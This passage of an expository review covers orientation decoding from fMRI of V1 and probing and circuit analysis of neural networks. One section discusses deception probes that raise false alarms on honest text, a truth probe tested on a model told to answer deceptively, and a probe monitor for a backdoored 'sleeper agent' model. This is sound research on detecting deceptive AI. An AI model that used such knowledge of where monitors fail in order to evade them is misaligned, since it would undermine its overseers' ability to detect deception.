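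Alink and colleagues reanalysed the responses to gratings and spirals from the 2013 experiment, using four small patches of V1. About 56% of the voxels preferred radial lines and 44% preferred lines at right angles to them. To check that the minority preference was not noise, they identified those voxels in the training data and used only them to decode the test data. These voxels gave 63% accuracy for gratings, compared with 75% for the voxels that preferred radial lines. For spirals, the voxels with the less common preference, for horizontal lines, gave 56%, which was only just significant.

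This is good evidence that one smooth radial map doesn't explain everything. It doesn't show that voxels detect individual columns, and the researchers didn't claim it did. They suggest that veins may drain blood unevenly from columns with different preferences, which would spread a bias over a few millimetres.

They also repeated the half-voxel shift and got a different result from Freeman's group. A shift of 1 mm significantly lowered accuracy in four of six comparisons. However, they shifted the images after the scan by averaging neighbouring voxels, which also blurs the data. Freeman's group moved the slices during the scan, which made theirs a cleaner test of the column explanation.

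### The frame

In 2014 Carlson simulated a V1 with no coarse orientation map. The simulated activity still appeared to have a radial bias, because the activity at the edges of a grating changed with its orientation. Some critics suspected a fault in the simulation. In 2017 Susan Wardle and colleagues, including Ritchie and Carlson, used fMRI to test whether decoding depends on these edges, comparing voxels for different parts of a ring-shaped grating. If it did, accuracy should have peaked at both the inner and the outer edge. Accuracy was highest near the inner edge and the centre of gaze, but did not peak again at the outer edge. Edges therefore seemed unnecessary for decoding, although they could still contribute.

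Roth, Heeger and Merriam (2018) ran the decisive test of whether the frame matters, in *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex*. A grating contains a single orientation only if it goes on forever. A frame that cuts it off or fades it out adds other orientations and stripe widths to the image. Roth and colleagues call the effect of these additions on measured activity "stimulus vignetting". It happens even with blurred edges, because any change in contrast is enough to cause it.

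A simulation of V1 used filters for every orientation and added up their responses at each place. The total should have had no orientation preference, but it showed a radial preference when the input was Freeman's ring-shaped gratings. The model then predicted a radial preference for gratings seen through a set of rings and the opposite preference for the same gratings seen through a set of wedges.

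Thirteen people viewed both kinds of display in the scanner, and their voxels' preferred orientations shifted by about 90° between the two, as the model predicted. Roth and colleagues also trained a classifier on the gratings with rings and tested it on those with wedges, and vice versa, and its accuracy was below chance. When they shifted the orientation labels by 90°, accuracy rose almost to the level reached when training and testing used the same frame. This means the classifier tended to confuse a vertical grating behind one frame with a horizontal grating behind the other.

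This was very strong evidence that the frame determined most of what the classifier used in that experiment. Within one kind of frame, the classifier was highly accurate and seemed to read the orientation of the stripes, so its dependence on the frame became clear only when the frame changed.

Roth and colleagues also looked for a contribution from columns. Smaller voxels should average over fewer columns and so show a stronger column signal, but 0.9 mm voxels gave the same results as 2 mm voxels. However, the correlations between the predicted and measured preferences of individual voxels were only 0.26 and 0.20, and de Lange and Ekman point out that this leaves room for other sources. The reviewers of *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex* cited the experiment by Wardle's group as evidence that the frame may not be the only source.

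The frame may also explain the intermingled preferences that Alink's group found. Their stimuli had thin grey lines between the tiles, some of which ran outwards from the centre like the edges of wedges. Roth and colleagues argue that such lines should make some voxels prefer tangential orientations to radial ones. This is a plausible explanation for the gratings but a weaker one for the spirals. Both spirals meet the rings and the outward lines at 45°, so the edges should affect them equally.

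### A map that remains

If the frame can produce a radial map on its own, there might be no such map in the brain. Roth, Kay and Merriam (2022) addressed this in *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1* by using photographs instead of gratings. They used a public data set in which eight people each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 different scenes over 30 to 40 scanning sessions.

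The study fitted two models to each voxel. The constrained model used the amount of contrast at each place and level of detail but ignored orientation, so it could account for the effects of the frame but not for a true orientation preference. The full model could also weight orientations differently. If the frame were the whole explanation, these extra weights should have formed no consistent map.

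On average, both models explained about 3.1% of the variation in new data, and the median was slightly higher for the constrained model. The full model had 57 parameters per voxel, compared with 8 for the constrained model, so it was more likely to fit noise. But its advantage grew with the quality of a voxel's signal, and it predicted new data better in the voxels with the best signal. Someone who looked only at the averages would have concluded that V1 voxels have no orientation preference.

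The preferences in the full model formed a smooth and mostly radial map. To check that this was not a side effect of the fitting, Roth and colleagues removed everything the constrained model could explain and fitted the full model to what was left. The map was nearly identical. When they instead fitted the full model to the constrained model's predictions, the map disappeared. This is convincing evidence of a coarse orientation map in the brain, although it depends on the constrained model describing the frame's effects well enough.

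The findings settle only whether a coarse preference exists apart from the frame, although Roth and colleagues say in their abstract that the findings settle a long-standing debate. They write that their study "does not directly bear" on which spatial scale classifiers use, because they trained no classifiers. They think fMRI signals probably combine coarse and fine information in proportions that depend on the scanner, voxel size and stimulus.

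### What is settled about V1

Researchers agree that they can decode the orientation of a grating from fMRI of V1. They also have good evidence that the frame can reverse a voxel's apparent preference, and that a weaker radial preference remains when a model accounts for the frame. The original results can be explained without uneven sampling of columns, though it may still contribute, and no one has fully explained away the evidence for fine detail from Alink's group. In a review, Gardner and Merriam argue against the idea that decoding lets fMRI resolve detail finer than its voxels, and note that a population of neurons with no orientation preferences can produce decodable signals. Merriam also co-wrote the Freeman and Roth papers, so the review is not an independent assessment.

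Small eye movements are another possible source of information for a classifier. People make them even when they try to keep their eyes still, and if the movements depend on the orientation of the stripes, a classifier could use their effect on brain activity. *No evidence for confounding orientation-dependent fixational eye movements under baseline conditions* found no sign of this dependence when people viewed gratings passively. However, *Evidence for confounding eye movements under attempted fixation and active viewing* found it in an experiment that included a task requiring attention to the gratings. A small change in the task may therefore give the classifier a new source of information.

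More recent work has extended the edge problem beyond fMRI. *Stimulus edges induce orientation tuning in superior colliculus* (2023) recorded from 363 neurons in a visual area of the midbrain in six mice. Neurons that responded to places near the edge of a grating became more selective for orientation when the edge was present. Researchers still use decoding accuracy to measure orientation information, as in *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* (2026). That study first removed the estimated effects of eye position, movement and reward from the fMRI data, which is sensible but would not remove an effect of stimulus edges.

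How much this matters depends on what a study claims. Kamitani and Tong also found that they could decode which of two orientations a person was attending to. Roth and colleagues note that this finding stands whatever the source of the signal, because it requires only that V1 activity differ with attention. Claims about what neurons prefer are much more vulnerable. Another group decoded orientation from the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eye and V1, and took this as a sign that its neurons prefer particular orientations. But they showed their gratings inside a ring, which could have produced the same result even if the neurons had no such preferences.

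## Probes and circuits in artificial neural networks

The argument about orientation in V1 lasted for years partly because brain researchers could measure only blood oxygen and could not overwrite the activity of chosen neurons to see the effect. Researchers who study artificial neural networks can record every number a network computes, change any of them and run the network again. They too began by training classifiers on the recordings, and they had to learn again that high accuracy does not show what a system uses. Many have since tried to find the part of a network that produces a given behaviour, and several studies have found more than one answer.

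### Three claims about a property

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations, and passes them on. In a language model, which predicts words from the surrounding text, each word has its own list of activations at every layer.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun, from these activations. To build one, a researcher runs labelled sentences through the network without changing its weights, records the activations $h$ at one layer, and trains the probe on them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write a linear probe as

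$$\hat{y}=g(Wh+b),$$

where $W$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and $g$ turns the result into a prediction.

Suppose a probe identifies nouns in new sentences with 95% accuracy. Someone might then make any of three claims:

1. The property is decodable, meaning that a classifier can predict it from the activations.
2. The network represents the property, meaning that the network itself has put the information into this form, and the probe has not worked it out from something else.
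3. The network uses the property, meaning that its output would change if this information changed.

The accuracy directly supports only the claim that the property is decodable. (Some writers reserve "represents" for information that a system also uses, as Ritchie and colleagues did when they criticised the decoder's dictum in neuroscience.)

In the two-cue example, a network that computes rule A answers with cue 1 and ignores cue 2, but a probe can still decode cue 2. If the network's first layer copies both cues and its output depends only on the copy of cue 1, a probe of that layer can decode cue 2 with 100% accuracy. If the layer copies only cue 1, a probe can still predict cue 2 with 58% accuracy, because the two cues agree in 58% of cases.

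A failed linear probe doesn't show that the information is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the information may be present in a form that a linear rule can't extract.

### Random labels

A probe can succeed by learning the task itself. If a network's activations preserve everything about the input, a large enough probe with enough training data can learn to predict anything that the input determines. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for the part of speech of each word, using 45 categories. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random category that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The random categories are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising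 its category.

They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

| Probe | Part of speech | Random categories | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes classify parts of speech almost equally well, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise arbitrary labels nearly as well as it can learn the real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer probably makes words easier to identify, which helps a probe memorise their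 labels.

Shuffling gives different labels to the same word, so an ordinary permutation test would miss this kind of memorising, just as it can miss a classifier that recognises individual patients.

Critics objected that the control task, which gives each word a random category, is too unlike language. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) notes that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same category in the control task, so the best model for that task purely memorises. The selectivity score therefore shows how easily a probe could have reached high accuracy by memorising, but not how much of its accuracy came from memorising.

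Researchers still use the idea, adapting it to the shortcut they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states, recorded while a model reasoned step by step, would lead to success when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting how early a state was. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among states from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average AUC of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another.

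### Properties that the task does not need

A network may represent a property that is irrelevant to its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the judgement. They then probed the networks for tense, using sentences in both past and present. For one network design, the probe was 78% accurate after past-tense training and 80% accurate after training on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. For the simplest design, both figures were about 82%.

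Much of this information came from the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words as they enter the network. The researchers had taken these from an earlier system trained on a large amount of text. When they started from random embeddings instead, accuracy on tense fell to between 61% and 64%, where chance is 50%. It was still about the same whether or not the training data varied in tense.

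They also built an artificial task in which the network had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings, which had no effect on the correct answer. A probe could still detect the "c" from the network's activations with accuracy well above chance, though accuracy was lower in smaller networks.

These experiments show clearly that networks carry information their task doesn't require, but not quite that the networks don't use it. A network trained without any present-tense sentences might still respond to the present tense in some way. Some present-tense sentences also probably got into the training data, because the automatic method for sorting sentences by tense agreed with the standard labels only 89% of the time.

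### Removing the information

To find out whether a network uses a property, a researcher can remove it and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. For a probe that separates two classes with weights $w$, the removal step is

$$\tilde{h}=h-\frac{w^\top h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

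The new activations satisfy $w^\top\tilde{h}=0$, so the probe gives every input the same score. Another probe may still succeed by using a different direction, so the researchers trained a new probe, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen directions.

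| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Word prediction after removing the property | Word prediction after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 categories | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 categories | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
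| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT's original accuracy at predicting words was about 94%. Removing information about parts of speech lowered accuracy far more than removing random directions, which is good evidence that this layer's part-of-speech information matters for predicting words. When the researchers gave the network the 12 categories back and retrained the prediction layer, accuracy rose from 62% to 97%, so the removal had probably not destroyed much else. Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but removing them did not lower accuracy.

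The result for grammatical relations is less convincing. To remove them, the procedure deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions of BERT's activations, and deleting 738 random dimensions was almost as damaging. Elazar and colleagues also found no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance for word prediction, but with only six properties they could have missed a fairly strong one.

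In the experiments in the table, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy was about 57% before they removed any information. Removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries a little when it predicts a hidden word.

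A network may use a property even if removing it does not hurt the network's performance. The network may have used the information in an earlier layer, as Elazar and colleagues suggest for phrase boundaries, or it may hold a second copy elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues note. A drop in performance does not prove that the network uses the property either, because removing it may also remove others that correlate with it.

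### A truth probe in Gemma-2-9B

More recent work has studied which parts of a successful probe correspond to information the model uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model from Google. They gave the model factual statements, instructed it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". The probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98.

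The researchers broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each list of activations as a sum of a few items from a dictionary of 16,384. These items are called features, but here a feature is a direction in the network's activations rather than something measured in the outside world. The researchers ranked the features by how closely each one lined up with the probe's weights, and separately by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to small changes in it. The top 200 features in the two rankings had only 22 in common, although this was more than the two to three expected by chance.

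They then subtracted chosen features from the activations and let the model finish its answer. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing an equal number of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the changes did not come from a general breakdown.

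Removing the features that ranked highly only for the probe shifted the probe's score about five times as much as removing the shared features. A probe can therefore depend heavily on activations that matter little to the model's answer. Features selected for the model's sensitivity to them did not necessarily have much effect on its answers either, as the top 16 changed only about 5% of them.

The order of the three groups was the same in repeated samples, but the gap was smaller than in the headline figures. When the researchers ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, removing the shared features changed 12.2% of answers and removing the probe-only features changed 8.5%. The effect of removing shared features peaked at 31% with 96 features and fell to 10% with 126, because the later features pushed the answer in the opposite direction.

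The probe had still found something the model uses, since removing its whole direction changed 18% of answers. Removing 16 features chosen for their actual contribution to the probe's score, which depends partly on how active each feature is, changed nearly as many. The evidence is therefore against using a probe's weights alone to decide which features matter, and it comes from one model, one layer and one autoencoder. The intervention also did not make the model honest. In one test, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and overall accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

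### Many equally accurate probes

A probe is itself a classifier, so many different probes can be equally good. Tiwari and colleagues also trained logistic regression probes with four strengths of penalty on large weights, including zero. All of them were 98% to 100% accurate on the training data. But of the 30 features with the largest weights under no penalty, only about 23 were also in the top 30 under the weakest penalty, 18 under the middle one and 4 under the strongest. The researchers left these probes out of their main analysis because the features a probe relied on depended on the penalty strength, which they would have had to choose arbitrarily.

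Interventions can help with that choice. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that probes without a penalty can decode a variable well along directions that fail when researchers intervene on them. Probes with a penalty chosen by how well such interventions worked largely avoided this problem. They tended to point in directions along which the activations vary a lot, as expected, because using a direction with little variation requires large weights, which the penalty discourages. The paper recommends choosing the penalty by how well interventions work rather than by decoding accuracy.

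Probe accuracy can also fail to show which layer matters. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both text and images, a probe reached 100% accuracy at all 32 layers, but single-layer interventions had the largest effect at layer 5.

### Deception probes on honest text

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, tested two published probes designed to detect when the language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct is being deceptive. One was built from pairs of honest and deceptive instructions about facts, and the other from role-play in which a character had a reason to lie. The new tests contained only text that was honest in context, so every alarm was false.

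In one test, the model played an actor rehearsing a scene and recited the line "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." In others, it was openly sarcastic, played a game called Wrong Answers Only, or spoke as a medieval peasant with the beliefs of that time.

| Honest text | False alarms |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, Wrong Answers Only, counterfactuals, reciting a line | 87% to 100% for both probes |
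| Speaking as an alien, paraphrasing a lie, translating a lie | Below 36% for both probes |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 96% for the role-play probe, 4% for the instruction probe |

The researchers conclude that the probes were not detecting an intention to deceive, and suggest that they responded instead to role-play, false statements or the general topic of deception. These explanations probably apply in different proportions to different tests. Both probes responded to a recited lie, but usually neither responded to a translated one, so the false content can't be the whole cause. Although both probes were presented as detectors of the same thing, their results differed by 92 percentage points on the medieval peasant test, which is the clearest sign that they had learned different rules from different training examples.

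Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that these figures apply only to the two probes and the test conditions. False alarm rates also depend on the cut-off, and the researchers averaged the instruction probe's scores over whole responses, although its developers had trained it on unfinished ones. But a broader study, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), supports the general point. It tested eight earlier probes on personas who hold false beliefs, and found that the mix of training data affected how well a probe separated the intended concept from others. Some probes that their developers had presented as deception detectors had in effect learned from examples of lying.

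A detector can be useful even if nobody knows how the model produces the behaviour, because a safety monitor only needs to raise the alarm at the right time. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and harmfully when it gave 2024. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues built a probe from the difference between answering "yes" and "no" to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. It detected the harmful mode with an AUC above 0.99. They thought it worked because the two modes produced very different activations, which many directions could have separated. However, the tests on honest text show that such a monitor may raise false alarms when the text differs from its training examples.

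### Circuits and how researchers score them

Researchers can also try to identify the computation a network performs, rather than look for information in a layer. A circuit is a part of a network claimed to produce a particular behaviour. A full explanation specifies which neurons and connections belong to the circuit and what each computes. If only one such explanation passed the tests, examining the inside of the network would identify the mechanism, which classification accuracy does not.

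Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether this is so. They describe two ways of working. Some researchers find a circuit first and then interpret it. They judge the circuit by its circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit, running alone, gives a different answer from the full network:

$$\text{circuit error}=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[S(x_i)=N(x_i)],$$

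where $S$ is the circuit and $N$ the network. This is one minus an accuracy score, with the network's answers as the labels. A circuit with zero error matches what the network does on those inputs, but its score is no better than any other accuracy at showing how the network does it.

Other researchers start with a candidate algorithm and look for neurons that carry it out. They use a stricter test, interchange intervention accuracy. Take XOR, the function that is 1 exactly when two inputs differ. One algorithm for it first computes OR (is at least one input 1?) and AND (are both 1?), and answers 1 if OR is 1 and AND is 0. To test whether certain neurons hold the value of OR, a researcher can proceed as follows:

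1. Run the network on the inputs (0, 0). According to the algorithm, OR is 0, AND is 0 and the answer is 0.
2. Run it on (1, 0), where OR is 1, and save the activations of the chosen neurons.
3. Run it on (0, 0) again, but replace those neurons' activations with the saved ones.
4. Make the same replacement in the algorithm. OR is now 1 and AND is still 0, so the answer should be 1.
5. Check whether the network also answers 1.

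Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. A value of 1 means their answers match for every swap tested.

### Tens of thousands of explanations for XOR

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 with zero circuit error.

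They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fit the activations and combine to give XOR. Each circuit had 535.8 such readings on average, or about 45,500 in total. Even a single neuron can have several. Suppose its activation is low for (0, 0), medium for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and high for (1, 1). The neuron computes OR if we count medium as 1, and AND if we count it as 0. The readings of later neurons have to fit that choice, and the possibilities multiply.

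Many explanations also passed the stricter test. The researchers tried only two of their 56 candidate algorithms for XOR, and found 159 ways of matching them to neurons with an interchange intervention accuracy of 1. Both algorithms had perfect matches, so the test identified neither the algorithm nor its location.

Some of these explanations are probably very similar, since two circuits that differ in a single connection are counted separately. But other networks had the same problem. The researchers trained many small networks on simple logic gates. When they increased the size of the hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had just one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had just one perfect match.

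### GPT-2 small under different analysis settings

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so the search method and its settings determine which one a researcher finds. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much the settings matter for GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, on a task that interpretability researchers have analysed many times. Given a text like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary".

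Mahale varied seven choices that an analyst has to make, including the search method, how to disable parts of the network, and how to score the result. Every option came from published software. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind that a company might file under the European Union's AI Act, such as "early layers, distributed" or "late layers, sparse". He fixed the plan publicly before the main experiment. If $n_c$ of the $N$ analyses give statement $c$, the probability that two randomly chosen analyses give different statements is

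$$F=1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

| Comparison | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| All analyses that gave a statement | 73.2% |
| Same method of scoring circuits | 59.4% |
| Statement mentions only the layers | 57.3% |
| Statement mentions only the layers, and both circuits are the same size | 27.1% |
| Random circuits, with the same two restrictions | 38.2% |

The most common conclusion, in 41% of analyses, was that the behaviour came from the early layers. The next most common, in 28%, was that it came from the late layers. In the last two rows of the table, circuits of the same size agreed more often than random ones, so the search did find something. But two analysts would still have named different layers about a quarter of the time.

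The headline figure of 73.2% is harder to interpret. Only 7,561 of 15,840 analyses produced a statement, and the scoring methods differed greatly in how often they did. A third of the surviving circuits had only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and the smallest circuits were right on about 51% of examples, close to guessing between the two names. Such circuits are poor explanations, whatever settings produced them. Circuits with 5,000 or more connections always led to the same statement, but so did random circuits of that size. The study therefore shows that published methods and settings lead to conflicting statements, but not that all those statements were equally good. It also covers only one small model and one task.

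*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that circuits that look different might still carry out the same computation. Mahale tested this by checking whether his circuits got the same examples right. They agreed on about 60% of examples, almost exactly the rate expected by chance given their separate accuracies. So the circuits he found can't simply replace one another, though some of the disagreement may come from the many small circuits that hardly worked.

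### Do the results carry over to large models?

Méloux and colleagues used tiny networks with only four possible inputs, apart from noise, so many explanations could easily fit. They accept that large language models may be different, but think anyone who claims this should explain why the problem would disappear. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. This only partly addresses the concern about size, because those layers had three neurons each.

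One of their results suggests that the problem may be less severe in networks trained on more tasks. When they trained a network of fixed size on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, and did not change significantly after that. A network with many tasks presumably has less spare capacity for alternative circuits. A large language model performs a huge number of tasks but also has a huge number of neurons, and the number of explanations increased as networks grew, so these experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

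Studies of real language models now provide some direct evidence of non-uniqueness. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines a strong form of it, in which two circuits both preserve nearly all of a model's performance on a task but share few connections. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. It also found that two standard ways of disabling neurons, setting them to zero and replacing their values with those from other inputs, gave completely different results for the same neurons.

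Sometimes several circuits explain a task because the network has more than one way of doing it. Researchers who studied the task with Mary and John found backup components in GPT-2 small that take over when others stop working. If two parts of a network can each do the job, an explanation that names only one is incomplete but not false. Redundancy can't explain cases where a neuron can be read as either AND or OR, though, because the two readings can't both describe the one algorithm that the network is supposed to be following.

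### Stricter tests and useful explanations

In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation. They see more promise in a stricter causal standard, under which an explanation has to account for all of the network's internal states and justify leaving any part out. A circuit can have no circuit error and still fail this standard, because it can reproduce every answer when it runs alone even if the full network relies on neurons outside it.

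Another response is to make the search for circuits more stable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and offers guarantees that limit such changes. These guarantees would help two analysts agree on a circuit but would not show that it was the right one, because a method can consistently pick the same circuit out of many that fit.

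Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. On a pragmatic view, close to van Fraassen's attitude to scientific theories, an explanation only needs to predict what the network will do and let people control it. They cite a dispute about a method that searches for directions in a network's activations by testing interventions. Critics argued that such an intervention could activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. The method's defenders replied, among other things, that its explanations still let people predict and manipulate the network. Both sides can be right if one wants to know how the network normally works and the other wants to change what it does.

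The pragmatic reply is persuasive for people with a specific task. Barez and colleagues describe a direction in the activations of several language models that strongly affects whether they refuse a request. Developers can use it to increase or reduce refusals without knowing how a model decides to refuse. The reply is weaker when rival explanations predict different results for untried interventions, because a developer who relies on the wrong explanation may wrongly predict what an intervention will do. It is also of little help to a regulator who wants to know how a system reaches its decisions and receives one report attributing them to the early layers and another attributing them to the late ones.

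## Experiments that tell equally accurate models apart

If a regulator receives two conflicting reports about a system, and they predict different outputs for some input, the regulator can have the system run on that input to see which report was right. The same approach works for classifiers with equal scores, and it often requires no access to their internals.

### Finding cases on which the accounts disagree

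The procedure has three steps:

1. List the rival accounts of how the model gets its answers.
2. Find or make inputs for which those accounts predict different answers.
3. Run the model on those inputs and record each answer, not only the share that is correct.

In the two-cue example, rule A follows cue 1, rule B follows cue 2, and rule C tosses a coin when the cues differ. All three give the same answer when the cues agree, so only the 42% of cases in which the cues conflict can separate the rules. Each cue is right in half of those cases, so all three rules have the same expected accuracy, and accuracy cannot tell them apart.

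| Rule | Accuracy when the cues conflict | Answers that follow cue 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 100% |
| B | 50% | 0% |
| C | 50% | 50% |

A few cases are enough to rule out B and C, but not every mixture of the two cues. A rule that follows cue 1 in a share $q$ of conflicts will do so $n$ times in a row with probability $q^n$. For $q=0.9$ and $n=10$ this is about 35%, so a model that follows cue 1 in all ten conflicts might still use cue 2 occasionally. After 59 answers in a row that follow cue 1, the researcher can reject any $q$ below 95% at the 0.05 level.

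The experimenter doesn't need to know the correct label of a conflict case, because only the model's answer matters. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) uses such cases to compare neural networks as models of human vision. A program gradually changes an image of random noise until two networks disagree about what it shows, and the researchers then ask people what they see. No answer can agree with both networks, so every answer is evidence against at least one. It may be evidence against both, since even the better network can be a poor model of human vision.

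### Five designs

Researchers use several kinds of experiment to separate rival accounts, and each supports a different conclusion. The table applies them to the two-cue rules.

| Design | Result for rules A, B and C | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Balance a suspected confound: choose test cases in which cue 2 matches the label half the time | Accuracy of 70%, 50% and 60% | Does the accuracy survive without help from cue 2? |
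| Set the cues in conflict | Cue 1 wins always, never and half the time | Which cue wins when they disagree? |
| Alter one feature at test time: reverse cue 1 and leave cue 2 alone | The answer changes always, never and half the time | Does this model's answer depend on cue 1? |
| Remove a feature and retrain: delete cue 1 and train a new model | The new model scores 70% in every case | Does the accuracy require cue 1? |
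| Test on data from another source, such as a second hospital | Depends on what is different there | Does the accuracy carry over to that source? |

Removing a feature and retraining is the easiest of these to misread, because the result describes a new model. If a hospital's network uses rule A, a new network trained without cue 1 will still score 70%, but the hospital's network could still be using cue 1.

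A large drop in accuracy after retraining without a feature is more informative, because if no model can match the original's accuracy without that feature, the original must have used it. But a poor training run would also lower accuracy.

Testing the original model on data from another source, such as a second hospital, can reveal a fall in accuracy, but the hospitals differ in many ways, so the test doesn't show which difference caused it. If accuracy holds up, the model may still be relying on a confound that both hospitals share.

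### Texture against shape

Convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, were the standard image classifiers of the 2010s. Many researchers thought these networks recognised objects by shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this on four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They made 1,280 images with style transfer, which repaints one picture in the texture of another. One image had the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant.

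People and networks both classified almost all the original pictures correctly, but they gave very different answers to the mixed ones. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

Geirhos and colleagues also repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped identify the object. An ordinary ResNet-50 had the right class among its top five guesses for 92.9% of normal photographs but only 16.4% of repainted ones. When they trained the same architecture on repainted images, it reached 79.0% on them, and its share of shape answers in the conflict test was 81%, compared with 22% for the ordinary network.

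The original network's accuracy fell to 16.4% when its usual textures disappeared, but a retrained network reached 79.0% without them. A researcher who had only retrained the network might have concluded that texture hardly mattered to the original.

The conflict test measures which cue a model follows when shape and texture disagree, not how much it relies on each cue in ordinary photographs. A network might, for example, add up evidence from shape and texture and give texture 10% more weight. When the two are equally clear and point to different classes, the network always follows texture. But in photographs with indistinct textures, shape determines the answer, so removing shape could still greatly reduce the network's accuracy.

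In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed images to reduce texture, and cut them into squares and shuffled the squares to disrupt shape. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy after smoothing and 83% after shuffling a 3-by-3 grid, which mostly disrupts an object's overall outline. With a 6-by-6 grid, which also breaks up the object's parts, it kept only 28%, compared with 76% for people. They concluded that these networks rely mainly on local shape. A ResNet-50 trained with more modern methods kept 62% with the 6-by-6 grid, so the weakness was not built into the architecture.

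The treatments differed in strength, so the comparison is not quite fair. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, smoothing left about half of the texture in the images, while shuffling the finer grid left less than a fifth of the shape. The larger fall in accuracy could be partly due to the harsher treatment.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They described each image with a fixed set of simple visual measurements and calculated

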